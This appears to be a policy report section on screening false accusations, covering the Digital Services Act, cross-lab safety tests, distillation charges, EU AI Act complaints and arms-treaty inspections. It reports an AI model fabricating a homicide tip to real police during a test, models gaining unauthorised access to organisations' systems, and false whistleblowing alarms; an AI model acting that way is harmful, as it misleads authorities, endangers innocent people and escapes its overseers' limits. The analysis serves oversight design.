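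### Suspending people who file bad notices

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period, the processing of notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn the sender first. To decide each case, it considers the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the sender's notices, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the sender's intention.

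Considering both the number and the share of unfounded notices protects a careful organisation that files many notices. A rule based on the number alone would treat a sender with 30 unfounded notices out of 10,000 the same as one with 30 out of 40. EscRepVote, the reputation mechanism with escalating penalties, would eventually give no weight to either sender, because any constant error rate drives a sender's score to zero.

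Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't cover a single false accusation against a main rival, because it suspends only senders who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices. The word "manifestly" also excludes most exaggerated reports. A suspended sender may be able to return under another name, although the Act generally requires notices to include a name and email address.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, but there is little public evidence of whether Article 23 deters competitors from sending unfounded notices. Platforms have to publish how many suspensions they impose for such notices, but these totals don't show whether the senders competed with their targets.

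The Act has a separate rule for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants this status to organisations that have relevant expertise and are independent of platforms, and can revoke it if too many of their notices are inaccurate. For AI monitors, priority could be a useful reward for accuracy because the organiser needs few resources to provide it, and an honest monitor that lost it could still file ordinary reports.

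### Acting before the check

These systems differ most in what happens to the target while it waits:

| Complaint | Time until a decision | Who bears the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Drug petition under 505(q) | Up to 150 days | Mostly the FDA and other petitioners, because approval can go ahead |
| Antidumping petition | About five months until provisional duties, about a year until the final decision | Importers and foreign producers |
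| Duty-evasion allegation | Up to 90 days until interim measures, up to 300 until the final decision | The importer |
| Bid protest | Up to 100 days | The winning bidder and the agency if the contract is on hold, otherwise the protester |
| US copyright notice | Often no independent check | The user whose material the platform removed |
| Hotel review on an open website | Usually no check | The hotel |

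A fast decision matters less if the target can keep operating while the complaint is pending. A drug petition that takes 150 days to resolve but does not delay approval may do less harm than a copyright notice that removes a shop's main product for three weeks.

But letting the target carry on is dangerous if the report is true. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $H$ the harm that a real violation does each day and $L$ what an innocent target loses for each day of suspension. Suspending the target before the check does more good than harm, on average, if

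$$pH > (1-p)L$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, 27% of accusations were true before rivals began filing reports, and 11% were true afterwards. Before rivals joined in, a platform should therefore have suspended a target immediately if the suspected violation would do at least 2.7 times as much daily harm as a wrongful suspension. Afterwards, the violation would have to do about eight times as much daily harm as a wrongful suspension. Suspected help with building a weapon would probably still justify immediate suspension, but a suspected misleading advertisement probably wouldn't.

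The FDA's rule is close to this, since it allows a delay only when public health requires one. For AI systems, a platform could often impose a milder restriction than full suspension, such as blocking only the type of action the report describes. This would reduce $L$ while preventing most of the harm.

Immediate suspension also changes $p$. Because it guarantees a rival a gain from every accusation, more rivals will file false ones, and a smaller share of reports will be true. A platform that estimates $p$ from records that predate suspensions will therefore suspend too many innocent targets.

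## Accusations in the AI industry and the rules for handling them

AI companies already test each other's models and accuse each other of breaking rules. Most of these accusations came from people rather than AI monitors, so they are better evidence of what a company can gain by accusing a competitor, and of how hard an accusation is to check, than of how AI monitors behave.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

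In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. On questions meant to expose invented facts, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI mentioned both the caution and the lost usefulness of these refusals, though a biased tester could have mentioned only one.

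Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model except o3.

Each company could answer the other in public. OpenAI accepted that its models had room for improvement and pointed to GPT-5, launched in early August, which Anthropic hadn't tested. Developers replace their models so quickly that an accused company can often reply this way. A verifier would then have to repeat the test on the new model to see whether the fault remained.

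A rival's test can also go wrong without any bad intent. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader made errors, and once OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3. A company that wanted to hurt Anthropic could have left the errors in and later called them an honest mistake.

OpenAI had little to gain from falsely accusing Anthropic's models. They were already on sale, so a bad test result carried no penalty and, unlike under Musk's proposal, couldn't delay a launch. Anthropic was also testing OpenAI's models and could have retaliated.

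### When the accuser controls access

Earlier that August, Engadget also reports, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from using Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI's programmers of using Claude while building new GPT models, in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI told *Wired* that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The accusation and OpenAI's reply could both be true, since OpenAI may have tested Claude and also used it for other work. No neutral body is known to have examined the usage records.

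Anthropic made the accusation, verified it and imposed the penalty. It may well have been right, and it gave up a paying customer by acting. But a company in that position can penalise a competitor without having to convince anyone else.

A ban like this could also stop the target from monitoring the accuser. If rival developers had to check each other's models, a company that expected a bad finding could accuse the tester of misusing its access and then block it. The rules would need to let safety testing continue during a dispute, as Anthropic promised to do, or give the testing to a neutral party.

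### Copying a competitor's model

The largest accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic identified the company |
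|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic described this evidence but didn't include the underlying records in the post. It said other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms, and it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Some outsiders could therefore check part of the case, though some of them compete with the accused companies.

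Identifying the culprit is difficult because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the traffic came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An impostor could also copy a public profile, although there is no sign that anyone framed these companies.

The accusation against DeepSeek covers only about 1% of the exchanges. A company could send 150,000 prompts by testing a competitor's model heavily, so the volume alone proves little. The content of the prompts is stronger evidence. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against a set of criteria, both of which are useful for training.

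Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. This claim is much harder to establish than the use of fraudulent accounts, because it requires knowing how good the models would have been without the extracted material. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

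### Replies and consequences

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. The fullest reply came after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model, and called it theft. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that K3 came out only two weeks after Fable 5. Other critics objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

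The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5's outputs. It is a weaker argument against last-minute use of those outputs, since some stages of training are short. In the February accusation, Anthropic said MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The timing of K3 is also irrelevant to the earlier charge against Moonshot, which predated Fable 5.

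The copyright objection is about how serious the conduct was. Breaking a company's terms of service is a contract dispute, but the word "theft" suggests a crime. If the critics are right about the law, the officials exaggerated, even if every alleged exchange took place.

More accusations followed, including one by OpenAI against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). That month, US agencies named six Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. The ministry also said that distillation was a common and neutral practice that US companies used too, which does not deny the charge.

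Agreement between two accusers is stronger evidence if each has its own records. OpenAI can see traffic to its own models that Anthropic can't, so OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot may add new evidence. A government advisory that relied on the companies' reports would add much less.

No court is known to have tested the evidence, but the accused companies still face consequences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Most of that threat comes from US chip restrictions, which have other motives besides the accusations.

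Diplomatic concerns can also determine whether a penalty follows. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a US panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the government held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel may have approved the listing for reasons unrelated to distillation.

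Anthropic used its February accusation to argue for those chip restrictions. The company has an ordinary reason to object to copying, and nobody has shown that its charges are false. But it would gain from a penalty on these competitors whether or not they copied Claude, so a verifier should ask to see the records.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A company may also accuse a competitor to justify its own conduct. In April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. Under that version, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had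 a similar provision.

The argument for these provisions is reasonable. If a dangerous model is already available, a second developer's strict safeguards prevent less harm and may drive customers to the careless developer. But the provisions also give each company a reason to find fault with the other.

Let $S$ be what a company saves by relaxing its safeguards. If an accusation lets it do so, a false report pays when

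$$qG + D + S - c - rF > 0$$

If $S$ is 20, the false report in the original example is worth 27 instead of 7, and the penalty must exceed 54 instead of 14. The company gets $S$ even if no outside verifier upholds the accusation, because it decides for itself whether its competitor's safeguards are weaker.

One false accusation could also make later ones true. Suppose company A wrongly accuses company B of having weak safeguards and relaxes its own in response. B can then correctly accuse A of having weaker safeguards and relax its own in turn, which makes A's original accusation accurate. An investigator who arrived after this would find weak safeguards at both companies and no obvious sign that the first accusation was false.

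A company might use evidence like the 2025 tests to justify relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI found that Claude was less resistant to jailbreaks, but both companies had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so the results didn't measure the protection on the versions customers used. An independent evaluator should have to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker before a company relaxes its own.

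### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test by Anthropic. Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page asked for tips about the case. On the police department's form, the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect.

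The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The police say their system flagged the tip as spam and never sent it to homicide investigators, but they didn't explain why. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip still entered police records and that the notification email, not the tip itself, went to spam.

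Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

The model had no known competitive motive and didn't name a suspect. In the whistleblowing experiments described earlier, models also raised false alarms without gaining anything, but the experiments used fictional organisations. The Philadelphia tip went to a real authority, which wouldn't have known that an AI system wrote it if the developer hadn't said so.

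A developer that benefited from a false report by its own system would have less reason to search its logs and even less reason to tell anyone what it found. If catching false reports depends on the developer's honesty, raising the penalty may only encourage the developer to keep quiet.

A reporting system could require each AI reporter to sign its reports with a key that identifies its owner, and to log what it read beforehand. This wouldn't stop someone from posing as a human witness on an open form. The spam filter isn't a good safeguard, because it didn't check the facts and might have blocked an accurate tip too.

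### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so competitors may complain. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to open an investigation.

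Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives "downstream providers" the right to complain to the European Commission's AI Office about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Downstream providers are companies that build an AI system around a model, whether their own or another company's, so a developer with its own chatbot could apparently complain about a rival.

The complaint has to give:

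- a point of contact at the company that provides the model;
- the relevant facts and the provisions that the company allegedly broke;
- the reasons for believing that it broke them.

The complainant may add other information, including any it has gathered itself. It doesn't have to cite a log entry or disclose that it competes with the target. It also doesn't have to say when it learned of the problem, as a US drug petitioner must.

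The AI Office screens these complaints. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act has no specific penalty for a baseless complaint and no counterpart to Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, which provides for suspending people who often send unfounded notices. National law may fill part of this gap.

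A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to dangerous models. Its members are not allowed to have ties to AI providers, so they have much less reason than a competitor to make a false report, but they know less about what goes on inside the companies.

The Act protects secrets reasonably well. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must keep source code and trade secrets confidential. The Act gives the complainant no right to see what the target hands over, so a company can't easily use a complaint to read its competitor's training log. It can still make the competitor spend time answering questions.

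### How arms treaties screen accusations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an explicit procedure for blocking abusive accusations. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it requires 31 votes, three-quarters of the Council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

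The inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of members object. This makes it hard for the target's allies to block a justified request, but a weak request will also get through if a quarter of the members support the accuser or don't vote. The Council reviews the case afterwards. If it finds that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

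The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and it can temporarily lose its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

| Procedure | Who may accuse | Who screens the accusation | Possible consequence of abuse |
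|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds | National authority | None specified in the Act |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | AI Office | None specified in the Act |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Member states | Council, which needs 31 of 41 votes to stop an inspection | Paying some of the costs |
| Nuclear test ban | Member states | Council, which needs 30 of 51 votes to start one | Paying costs, suspension of rights |

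No state requested a challenge inspection during the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred violations, or states may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. As a result, there is no record of how well the treaty's filter for such requests separates good ones from bad ones.

If a council of AI companies had to vote to stop an inspection, the target's other competitors would profit by letting it go ahead, however weak the accusation, because they would share the customers the target lost. The council would need members who don't compete with the target, such as governments or independent experts.

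The chemical weapons treaty lets an inspected state protect secrets through "managed access". The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for specified substances, and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't hiding a violation. Similarly, an innocent AI developer could refuse to show its whole training log and still avoid the penalty if it could prove its total in some other way.

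### Verifying AI agreements without an accuser

With a challenge inspection, the accuser chooses the target and the moment. Routine checks of every party avoid this. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one for agreements that limit large training runs:

1. AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
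2. The developer keeps a detailed record of each training run.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match runs the developer has declared.
4. The developer repeats short parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, to show that the records are genuine.

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If those chips hold fingerprints of the run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors don't need a tip to find the run, and an inspection doesn't suggest guilt because everyone is inspected. The developer's secrets stay on its own computers or on trusted ones. But inspectors would miss chips they didn't know about, so accusations from rivals would still help find hidden data centres.

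*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A verifier with several sources of evidence could check a rival's accusation against chip records before disturbing the target. But engineers still have to build or thoroughly test much of this equipment, and a whistleblower's report would need screening like any other accusation.

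An outside investigator can already examine a company's secrets if the company agrees. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

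In that case the target agreed to the investigator and the terms. A company accused by a rival might refuse access or insist on a lenient investigator, while the rival might want a hostile one. Developers could avoid arguing over the choice by agreeing on a list of acceptable investigators before any dispute, then picking one at random when a dispute arises.
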